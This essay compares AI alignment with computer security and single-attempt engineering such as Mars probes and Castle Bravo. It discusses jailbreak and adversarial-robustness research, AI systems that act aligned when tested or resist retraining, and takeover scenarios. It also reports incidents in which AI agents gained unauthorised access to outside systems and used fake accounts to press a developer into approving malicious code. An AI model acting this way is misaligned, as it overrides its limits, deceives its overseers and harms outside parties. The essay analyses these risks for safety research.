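Buyers also find it hard to tell secure from insecure software. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars on sale are worth $3,000, half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer about $2,000, so owners of good cars refuse to sell. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends an extra year on security has a similar problem, because customers cannot see the difference and may already have bought a rival's product. Anderson therefore considered it rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

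Independent evaluation should help, but European governments let manufacturers choose and pay their own evaluators, and manufacturers looked for lenient ones. A customer can judge an AI model's usefulness in an afternoon but has no practical way to judge its alignment. The same pressures may therefore affect AI unless liability or regulation counteracts them.

### The rare case that an opponent looks for

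According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book draws a more specific lesson from the field, which is that security engineers have to guard against intelligent adversaries looking for flaws as well as ordinary errors. Testing can give a good estimate of how often ordinary errors will happen, but it can be almost useless for estimating what an adversary will find.

A random guess has a one in ten billion chance of opening a lock with a ten-digit code, so a tester who tried a million random codes would almost certainly declare the lock secure. But if the lock clicks faintly whenever a digit is correct, a thief who notices can work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 100 attempts. The tester's result was accurate for random guessing, but nobody who wants to open the lock will guess at random.

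The 3/n rule that engineers can apply to reactors and aircraft depends on trials that resemble real use. A systematic difference between test conditions and real use is called distribution shift. An attacker creates one on purpose by steering the system towards whatever the tests left out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to similarly exploit whatever its developers' safeguards left out. According to *AI safety mindset*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, such a system may pursue its objective in clever ways that its designers did not foresee.

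An AI could also respond to the tests themselves. Yudkowsky's list of difficulties, hosted on MIRI's website, includes an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He expects this problem to appear naturally only in very capable systems, so not finding it in weaker systems would not rule it out in stronger ones. He also warns that a problem developers have patched at one level of capability may return at a higher one.

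### What defenders got right

The pessimists' account leaves out some successes, the clearest of which is strong encryption. The US government chose the cipher AES in 2001 after a public competition in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. Its shortest keys have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The best published attack on the full cipher reduces that work only about fourfold. Spies and criminals usually steal the key instead, or read the message on a phone before the phone encrypts it. Cipher designers have advantages that most programmers lack, including a short design that rarely changes and an exact definition of success.

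Nobody has proved that AES is secure, however. People trust it because experts have tried to break it for more than two decades and failed. That kind of evidence can mislead. Researchers had studied another encryption method, SIKE, for about ten years, and it had reached the fourth round of a US government competition. In 2022 two mathematicians broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. AI systems produced new results in cryptography in 2026, but none is known to have given attackers a practical way to read data encrypted with AES. The results still weaken this example a little, because decades of failure by human experts are less reassuring once AI can search for attacks too.

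Ross Anderson had suggested two ways to avoid the result he calculated, and engineers have since made both work. One was to find a single change that removes a large class of bugs. Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, which has long been a major source of serious vulnerabilities. Newer languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of these mistakes. Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. The yearly number of memory vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and to less than 20% in 2025.

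Google estimated in 2025 that its C and C++ code had contained about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. It had found only one in about five million lines of Rust, and that was before release. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, but that can hardly explain a rate several thousand times higher.

Anderson's other suggestion was to make the critical part of a system small enough for people to find every bug in it. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a mathematical proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves exactly as its specification requires. seL4 was much the kind of kernel that the Air Force panel had asked for in 1972. Engineers later used it in an unmanned helicopter, and professional attackers who already controlled one part of the onboard computer could not reach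 the flight controls. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and assumes that the hardware works correctly. It also depends on an exact specification, which nobody can yet write for an aligned AI.

Large consumer products have improved as well. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker knows about it. Google's researchers counted 100 of them in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers are among the most complicated programs people use, and they constantly open files from strangers, but *Google GTIG: 90 zero-day flaws exploited in 2025* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attacks on browsers fell to historic lows.

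Society also functions despite the breaches. The losses reported to the FBI for 2025 were less than 0.1% of the American economy, and even if true losses were ten times as high, they would be less than 1%. Banks reverse payments, companies restore data from backups, and police occasionally catch the criminals. This is a good reason for optimism about AI failures of the same kind, but it is weak evidence about failures that destroy the means of recovery.

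### What AI changed in 2025 and 2026

Finding a serious vulnerability used to require scarce skills and often weeks of work. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

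Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected partners access so they could fix their own software. Epoch AI notes that, according to Anthropic, the model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Gamblin writes that one Anthropic model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla fixed in a single release, and that a newer model found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed two versions later.

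Epoch AI counted 4,275 new catalogue entries in January 2026 and 17,223 in November. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, the security expert Schneier (2026) responded to the surge by writing "It is a new world out there". Wider cataloguing explains some of the increase, but the share of entries of high or critical severity also rose, from 41% in 2025 to 50% in the first eleven months of 2026. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine.

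Specialists underestimated the surge. In February, FIRST, an association of security teams, predicted a 2026 total of about 59,000, with a 90% chance of falling between 30,000 and 118,000, as SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports. By midyear its forecasters expected roughly 66,000, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Epoch AI's count passed 66,000 in September, and it will exceed 118,000, the top of the original range, if December is like November.

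Attackers have gained too. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosed flaws with those attackers used. Attackers used 141 flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). The annual rate was therefore about two-thirds higher. Disclosures grew slightly faster, so the share of disclosed flaws that attackers are known to have used stayed at roughly one in 400.

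Google did not find a flood of new zero-days. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published patches, which reveal the flaws they fix, and then attack anyone who has not installed them, than to find new flaws. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the flaw's announcement, one group of hackers was exploiting it, and by the end of the week five more groups were too.

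So far, AI has helped defenders most where they can install corrections quickly. Mozilla can update most copies of Firefox within days, and attackers can then no longer use the corrected flaws in those copies. But a small company with an old router may never install a patch, and publishing the patch can leave that company worse off. It is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders have gained more across society as a whole.

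Ross Anderson's example suggests how the balance might change later. Suppose AI multiplies both sides' testing by the same factor. Suppose also that the defender searches for a year before the attacker starts, and fixes every bug it finds.

| Testing by each side, compared with Anderson's example | Share of bugs the defender fixes first | Bugs the attacker then finds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1% | 1 |
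| 10 times | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | more than 99.99% | 0.05 |

At first, extra testing mostly helps the attacker, because plenty of bugs remain. Eventually the defender runs out of bugs to fix, and the attacker finds almost nothing. Some real bugs are harder to find than others, so the hardest would last longer than the table implies, and each new feature partly restarts the process. The calculation still shows why the head start Anthropic gave its partners matters, and why a bad year or two for defenders would not prove that attackers will keep the advantage.

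### How well AI models resist attack

AI models have also failed against opponents. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make image-recognition systems mislabel a picture. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In a well-known 2014 case, a system correctly labelled a photograph as a panda but labelled the altered version a gibbon, with 99% confidence.

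Researchers proposed many defences, and others defeated most of them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more in 2020. The inventors had usually tested their defences against existing attacks, whereas a real opponent would study the defence and design a new attack for it.

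Progress was slow. On a standard test with small pictures, the best systems label well over 99% of ordinary images correctly. When an attacker may alter each image slightly, the best systems labeled about 45% correctly in 2018 and 74% in 2024. After a decade of work, a large research community had not solved the problem even for tiny pictures and a narrow, precisely defined kind of attack.

A more capable system is not automatically more robust. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find its weaknesses. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat it. KataGo's developers then trained KataGo to resist the attack, but researchers later found new attacks that defeated this defence and two others.

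Language models have the same difficulty with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested twelve recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

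Layered defences have done better. In early 2025 Anthropic added separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers, and the success rate of jailbreaks in its automated tests fell from 86% to 4.4%. Four people still got through every stage of a public challenge soon afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested, but that the time they needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That is a substantial gain against a casual criminal, who may give up, but it offers much less protection against an opponent that can work tirelessly and run many copies of itself.

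### Whether a misaligned AI is an opponent

The comparison with computer security holds in part, because people will attack AI models whatever the models' own aims are. It is less clear whether the AI itself would be an opponent. AI developers train the system they are worried about, so they can influence its aims, whereas security engineers can't influence what attackers want. *AI safety mindset* describes the task as configuring an AI so that it does not become adversarial, and developers who succeed at this will not have to outwit it.

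*IABIED Book Review* collects other objections to the comparison. Training adjusts every part of a neural network directly, which gives developers finer control than they would have over a person or an animal. Engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a network with little effect, while removing a piece of a cryptographic protocol usually breaks it. Larger networks are also often more robust, whereas larger programs tend to have more flaws.

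The argument from control over training is the better one. Image-recognition systems also tolerate a lot of random damage, but they still fail when somebody chooses the damage carefully. A network's ability to survive the removal of a part is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to an opponent.

Even control over training has limits, because developers reward behaviour and cannot directly choose the aim that produces it. The review describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved it after training, the AI still went to the end and usually missed the coin. The AI had learned to go to the end of the level, which had earned the same rewards in training as collecting the coin.

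That AI was misaligned, but it was not an opponent. It did not hide its mistake, and the researchers could correct it by placing the coin at random during training. A misaligned AI becomes an opponent when it understands that its developers would change its aims and can act to prevent it. The review points out that such a system would have a reason to avoid retraining, because with different aims it would achieve less of what it currently wants.

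Training can also produce some of the effects of an attack without any hostile intent. It reinforces whatever earns a high score, including bad answers that the person or program doing the scoring mistakes for good ones. Over millions of attempts, it may find flaws in the scoring that random checks would miss. Developers therefore need some of the habits of security engineers even if their models have no intent to deceive.

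AI developers also have advantages that a bank guarding against burglars lacks. They can copy the AI, examine its internal workings, and test it in a million simulated situations before they trust it with a real one. These advantages are less useful if the AI can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Computer security's poor record therefore applies mainly to cases in which training has already gone wrong. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of that should use the record to estimate what would happen in those cases, not how often alignment would fail overall. Even in those cases, the precedent may be too hopeful. Human attackers are about as intelligent as defenders and still often win. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being superintelligent. A hostile superintelligence would be far more capable than its guards, and no security engineer has contained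 an opponent like that.

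## Projects that allow only one attempt

Airlines, carmakers, nuclear companies and software makers all learned from failures that somebody survived. Pessimists think these industries are therefore a poor guide to superintelligence, which they expect to allow no second chance after a failure. They look instead to space probes, wars and tests of new weapons for precedents.

### What the argument claims

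Yudkowsky set out the argument at length in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It has four steps:

1. At some point developers will run an AI system that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. Until then, they can learn only from systems too weak to do that, since any other experiment might be the last.
3. The stronger system will differ from the weaker ones in many ways, including how much it could gain by turning against people.
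4. Safety methods therefore have to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody has tested them.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book, where they call the two periods Before and After. The third step of the argument would hold even if AI systems thought exactly as people do. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a patient thief would repay the ten dollars.

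Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than critics sometimes assume. He accepts that experiments on weaker systems are useful, and he does not assume that a superintelligence would take over instantly or that its every error would be fatal. He points out that a shoe company can redesign its shoe many times but usually gets only one chance to succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, he argues that if several superintelligent systems are meant to keep one another in check and the whole arrangement fails, nobody will be able to try a different one.

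One commenter on the essay asked whether the idea of having only one attempt adds anything, since nobody can recover from any form of extinction. Another replied with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. People would have to deflect it before impact, but if the first mission failed, they might still have time to launch a second. Launching a superintelligence is different because the attempt itself could leave nobody able to try again.

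### Two spacecraft lost at Mars

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. Its main mission ended that November, but the lander kept working until 1982. Its batteries were wearing out by then, so engineers sent new instructions for charging them. The instructions overwrote the data that aimed the lander's antenna, and nobody heard from the lander again. Yudkowsky uses the case to show that an error can destroy the means of correcting errors.

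Mudgway's *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (1983) confirms the main point of Yudkowsky's account but not every detail. The antenna that lost its aim had pointed directly at Earth, not at the Viking orbiter as Yudkowsky writes; controllers had switched the orbiter off in August 1980. Yudkowsky and NASA date the faulty command to 11 November 1982, while Mudgway gives 19 November.

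Mudgway also explains why one mistake did so much damage. The lander had two radio receivers, but one had already failed, and the other worked only through the steerable antenna. Ten months before the accident, engineers had prepared for the loss of the second receiver by programming the lander to start transmitting automatically after about two months without a command. Those transmissions used the same antenna, so the safeguard also depended on the data that the new instructions overwrote. This was a common-cause failure, like the flooded generators at Fukushima. Engineers worked out where the bad data would point the antenna and sent commands for months. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that they had given up hope of restoring contact, though they would listen one last time for the automatic signal in May.

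Viking 1 also counts against the pessimists, because its landing was a critical try that succeeded. No American spacecraft had landed on Mars before, and nobody could have repaired this one. An identical lander touched down safely about six weeks later. The fatal command came long after the mission had achieved its main aims. The case therefore gives little reason to think that first attempts usually fail. It is better evidence that operators can correct a distant machine only while they have a link to it. Developers who plan to correct a superintelligence by retraining it would rely on a similar link, which the AI might cut on purpose.

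Controllers lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky attributes the loss to an explosion when the engine restarted. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) placed the failure earlier, while the spacecraft was pressurising its fuel tanks, 68 hours before the engine was due to fire. Controllers had turned off the transmitter during pressurisation to protect it, so the board had no data from the moment of failure. Of about 60 explanations it considered, the board found it most probable that oxidiser had seeped through some valves during the eleven-month flight and met fuel in the tubing, which then burst, but it could not prove this.

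The reason the valves had to hold for so long supports Yudkowsky's argument better than his own account does. According to FYI's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Early pressurisation had caused trouble on other spacecraft, so in February 1992 managers decided to wait until Mars Observer reached Mars. Valves meant to work for five days near Earth then had to last eleven months, much of it in greater cold. If the board's explanation is right, the spacecraft was lost because managers applied a lesson from other missions' failures to a different mission.

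The board also found that the project had relied too much on its heritage, meaning the good record of the hardware, software and procedures it reused. Mars Observer began as a modified version of an Earth-orbiting satellite. Engineers changed some systems so much that the old record no longer applied, and used others unchanged in conditions they were not designed for. Boeing made a similar mistake when it treated the 737 MAX as a familiar aircraft. However, the board's findings also suggest that more careful engineers might have saved Mars Observer. One of its concerns was that the parts separating fuel from oxidiser were inappropriate for an interplanetary mission.

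NASA could try again with its next orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, which carried copies of most of Mars Observer's instruments and reached Mars in 1997. It worked for nine years. NASA then lost it through a chain of events that began when controllers wrote commands to the wrong place in its memory, much as they had with Viking 1.

A former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability* used cubesats, small satellites often built by universities and start-ups, as a rough base rate for beginners. Until about 2009, around half of all cubesats never made contact or failed within days of launch, but the share later fell to about 20%. The engineer attributes much of the improvement to companies launching many copies of one design and universities buying parts that had already been used in space, which meant fewer missions were first attempts.

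### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. French commanders expected the wooded hills of the Ardennes to delay an attacker long enough for them to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through too quickly, and France surrendered within six weeks. The French had prepared for years, using the lessons of the First World War, but they had no chance to rebuild the line using what they learned from the invasion.

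Historians attribute the defeat to more than the forts. Yudkowsky writes that the line also covered France's borders with countries Germany might invade first, but the strongest forts stopped short of most of the Belgian border. History Hit's *3 Graphics That Explain the Maginot Line* gives Ariel Roth's view that France built the line largely to discourage a direct attack and push any invasion into the Low Countries, which would give the army time to mobilise. The line succeeded in that respect. Unseen Histories' *What Was The Maginot Line?*, about Kevin Passmore's history of the line, calls the Allied armies' advance into Belgium the fatal error. The plan to advance owed much to a rejection of purely defensive war.

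The French did misjudge the Ardennes, though. According to doc.surf's *Maginot Line*, General Maurice Gamelin thought the region an unlikely route and expected any crossing to be slow enough for a counter-attack. After the Allies learned of the original German plans in January 1940, the Germans changed them and aimed their main attack at this weak point. The French therefore faced an opponent who looked for their worst assumption, as security engineers do and Mars Observer's engineers did not.

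Byrnes, who largely shares Yudkowsky's fears, pointed out in the comments that Germany also had only one attempt, and it succeeded. In a war between equals, each side has about an even chance. Having only one attempt makes failure more serious, but a forecaster cannot judge how likely failure is without knowing how hard the task is and how far the real conditions differ from the tests. France also had allies who survived and helped free it four years later, whereas humanity would have none.

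### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers' best guess for the yield was 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. It released 15 megatons, almost double the top of that range. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and exposed islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation.

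The error came from the fuel, which the United States had not used in a bomb before. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that 40% of the fuel's lithium was lithium-6, and that the designers did not realise how much the fuel as a whole would add to the explosion. They thought the rest, lithium-7, would stay inert, but fast neutrons break it apart and produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction. The designers' range allowed for uncertainty about the reactions they had included, but no such range can cover a reaction left out of the calculation. A developer who estimates the risk from a new AI system can make the same kind of mistake, however wide the stated margin.

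Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated correctly that it could not. As Byrnes puts it, someone who fears that a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere gains little by first testing one a tenth as large, then one two-tenths as large. Only an understanding of the physics could show that the full-sized bomb was safe. Theory can therefore make a single attempt safe, but an error in the theory may go unnoticed until the attempt, as happened with the physicists' calculation for the Castle Bravo test.

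### How engineers succeed the first time

Byrnes worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the corona, the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the component in space before launch or repair it afterward, but it worked. Byrnes's February 2026 article *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how teams like this one build things that must work the first time.

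Engineers on these projects start with an exact specification. For example, a sensor must report a measurement every so many milliseconds, within stated limits on noise and drift, over a stated range of conditions. The engineers then build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts, including their failure rates. They heat, freeze, shake and irradiate the hardware, and compare detailed measurements with the predictions. They also check every stage of assembly, so that the device they launch matches the one they analysed.

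Comparing the measurements with predictions matters more than whether the device passes. By the 3/n rule, a few trials without failure are very weak evidence of reliability, and even weaker evidence about conditions the laboratory cannot reproduce. But if hundreds of measurements match a model built from known physics, the engineers have good reason to trust its predictions for the corona. A mismatch is a sign that the model leaves something out, even if the device works.

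Parker's flight path also helped its team by bringing the spacecraft closer to the Sun in stages. It first entered the corona in April 2021, on its eighth pass, so controllers could watch how it performed in gradually harsher conditions. NASA prepared for the first Moon landing in a similar way. Two months before Apollo 11, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to about 15 kilometres above the surface. Each mission still included something nobody had done before, but its engineers had made the last step as small as they could.

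Byrnes argues that AI developers have neither an exact specification nor a deep understanding. He thinks a capable system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it obeyed only to the letter, even though such a list looks easier to write than a full specification for an AI that runs a company. If the system obeyed the spirit of the rules, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of rules. He suspects a useful specification would describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, but admits he does not know how to write one or test a system against it.

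Some commenters were more hopeful. One noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and another said that current models seem fairly easy to align this way. A third cited Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, in which engineers specify the outcomes and hazardous states to avoid rather than every detail of normal behaviour. This answers the first half of Byrnes's argument well, since people can describe some unacceptable outcomes quite precisely, but it doesn't provide the understanding needed to predict whether an AI will avoid them. Byrnes distinguishes reliability in familiar conditions from robustness in new ones. A car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain, and language models that behave well in ordinary use can still be jailbroken.

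Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, points out that rocket engineers also have the advantage of being able to test a capsule with a dummy instead of an astronaut, because the capsule works the same way with either. A capable AI may notice the difference between a test and real use, and act on it. Even an AI that behaves the same way in both might change its mind later, after working for a long time alongside many copies of itself and encountering arguments that no test included.

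### Failures that leave people able to learn

Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims, that alignment has to work on the first critical try and that nobody can learn anything about it beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, now a researcher at Anthropic, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their own methods.

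Both replies came up again in the comments on *Irretrievability*. Yudkowsky's defenders objected that he was asking whether people would learn enough, and had never denied that they could learn. One gave the example of a painter who wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent, and said it does not help to tell the painter that selling pictures brings in money.

Marks answered that he understood the distinction and still disagreed. In his view, AI at each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work with weaker systems can substantially change that chance. How much it helps depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky has listed many ways such work could fail without addressing the best reasons to expect it to help.

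Events have partly supported Christiano and Marks, because AI systems have misbehaved seriously in ways that people noticed and survived, as when agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But a survivable failure helps with later systems only if it exposes a cause they share. The lesson from the Comet's windows applied to every pressurised airliner. Mars Observer, however, may have been lost because its engineers followed the lesson about early pressurisation.

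Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, warns against finding the phrase itself alarming, because the danger depends on the chance of failure. Sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try if the bottle might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. People have also succeeded at difficult things the first time, such as the Moon landing, usually after practising on something similar with less at stake. Carlsmith thinks the main fear about AI is that such practice will not be similar enough to the real attempt, and that this claim needs its own argument.

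He also questions whether a critical try has to happen at all. It depends on AI systems becoming able to take over, and he distinguishes four ways in which they could:

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How hard the situation is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system alone | That system tries | Possible to avoid, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough to stop any single system |
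| Several systems together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several systems separately, within a short time | All of them seek power at about the same time, for example during a war | Harder still, because preventing them from communicating is not enough |
| Several systems separately, over a long time | One after another seeks power | Easier than the short version, because people have time to deal with each |

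Carlsmith recommends working to ensure that no single AI system could ever defeat everyone else. This could still be useful even though, as Yudkowsky would point out, it is another plan that people cannot retry if it fails. If a takeover required many systems to turn against people at once, developers could survive the failure of any one of them and study what went wrong.

### If alignment were as easy as the steam engine

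Hubinger expects developers to succeed if alignment turns out to be only as hard as building the steam engine, which is near the easy end of Olah's scale. Michael Dickens disagrees, pointing out in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that inventors did not get the steam engine right the first time. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698, but it had so many problems that he eventually stopped trying to improve it. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot produced a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. Engineers had not learned to fit brakes from decades of experience with pumps, because pumps are stationary. By Dickens's account, Cugnot's vehicle had none, and he is said to have driven it into a wall.

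Dickens then imagines a company that has aligned an AI slightly too weak to kill everyone. The company builds a stronger model, and the old methods fail in a way that engineers could fix with a little more work. The new model hides the problem during testing and escapes before they fix it. In a second version, the company knows how to align the model but skips some of the work because a rival is close behind. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10% even if alignment is easy and today's methods carry over to superintelligence.

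Commenters raised three objections. First, Olah's scale may measure the total effort that alignment requires, including the effort to succeed on a critical try, in which case Dickens has counted the same difficulty twice. Second, AI development is more continuous than the step from a pump to a vehicle, because companies train many smaller models before each larger one. Third, Dickens shows only that a new and fatal problem could appear at the next step. To conclude that people would probably die, he would need to show that such problems are common.

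The last objection is the most serious, because a story about one missing part cannot establish a probability. But Dickens is right that how much effort a problem needs is different from how many failures it allows. Steam boilers were still exploding a century after Cugnot's vehicle, and in 1865 an explosion on the American steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people. If "as hard as the steam engine" means as much work as engineers put into the steam engine, then it includes a lot of learning from accidents, and anyone facing a critical try would have to learn the same things another way.

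### What the two sides accept and what they dispute

Yudkowsky and most of his critics in this debate agree more than their tone suggests. They accept that a successful AI takeover would leave no second chance, and that people will probably face at least one critical try if they keep building more powerful systems. They also accept that work on weaker systems teaches something, and that people sometimes succeed on a first attempt. Someone can accept all this and be either optimistic or pessimistic. Christiano, for example, thinks people can learn a great deal before the critical try, but still expects them to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence with today's methods.

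Their main dispute is about how much of that learning will still apply when it matters. Kokotajlo clarifies this by treating both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is barely a first try, while sending a rocket into orbit when none has ever left the atmosphere clearly is one. Developers can make an attempt less of a first by testing under much more realistic conditions, and less critical by adding monitoring and other safeguards that would contain a failure.

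They also disagree about how likely each attempt is to fail. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. He would put the chance of success on a single critical try at about two-thirds if ordinary human overconfidence were the only problem he saw in AI development. At those odds, at least one of two independent tries would fail more often than not. The table extends his calculation to lower risks and more tries.

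| Chance that each critical try fails | At least one failure in 1 try | In 2 tries | In 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 56% | 87% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The totals would be lower if a method that worked once became more likely to work again, as optimists expect. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at 80–90% if companies race ahead with their current plans, because he also accounts for competitive pressure, secrecy and poor understanding of how AI works. Someone who thinks experiments on weaker models can reduce the risk per try to one in a hundred could accept everything in the first paragraph of this comparison and still expect people to succeed. Neither the lost spacecraft nor the Moon landing shows which row of the table applies to AI.

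## Whether lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones

The chance of getting through a critical try depends largely on how well lessons from weaker AI models carry over to stronger ones. Lessons carried over well in aviation because airlines flew aircraft constantly, manufacturers changed designs slowly, and investigators worked out why aircraft crashed. AI companies have a lot of experience with ordinary use, but they change their models far faster than Boeing or Airbus changes an airliner, and they have only recently begun to let outsiders investigate serious failures.

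### What a billion users can reveal

More than a billion people use AI, so they find common faults quickly. If people held a billion conversations a day, a fault that happened in one in ten million of them would occur about 100 times a day.

However, people can report only the failures they notice. Plane crashes are always noticed, but a user who might complain about an invented quotation can accept a subtly flawed analysis and never report it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at the work itself, especially when the work is hard to check.

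Most of the record also comes from situations where a serious failure was impossible. A chatbot that suggests recipes, for example, has no opportunity to break into a computer. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, in transcripts that the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

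The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a much worse experience with Claude Mythos 5 when it gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

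| Transcripts or runs | Serious cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |
| 141,000 cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 |
| 43 runs of AISI's exercise with internet access on | 9 runs | about 1 in 5 |

These rates do not measure the same thing, because the models differed and, in Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been wrongly told it was in a simulation with no internet access. But they show how little an average over all uses reveals about the few uses in which a model has both a reason and an opportunity to do harm.

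The situations that worry pessimists most are rarer still. Suppose a company lets its AI models do much of the work of building 30 successors and finds no sabotage. By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only sabotage rates above about 10%, and only if the company would have noticed any sabotage.

A large record of past use can also stop applying when conditions change. In Downer's example, engineers could normally estimate the reliability of US infantry rifles from such records. Much of that data lost its value in Vietnam, even though the rifles were the same, because the air was unusually humid and the soldiers' discipline had changed. AI companies change both the product and the conditions of its use, often several times a year.

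### What has changed between generations of models

The leading models still learn first by predicting vast amounts of human writing, and this gives optimists much of their confidence. Transformer recalls a 2019 debate between Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun over whether an AI could ever come to understand human values. Prominent systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Models that learn from human writing pick up ideas such as harm and honesty. Anthropic relies on this when it trains Claude on a constitution, a written statement of how Claude should act and why.

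Other parts of the design have changed a lot. Developers now add much more trial-and-error training, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, and models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Earlier chatbots answered one message at a time, but models now work for hours or days with software tools. Companies also run many copies of a model at once and let some of them divide up a task.

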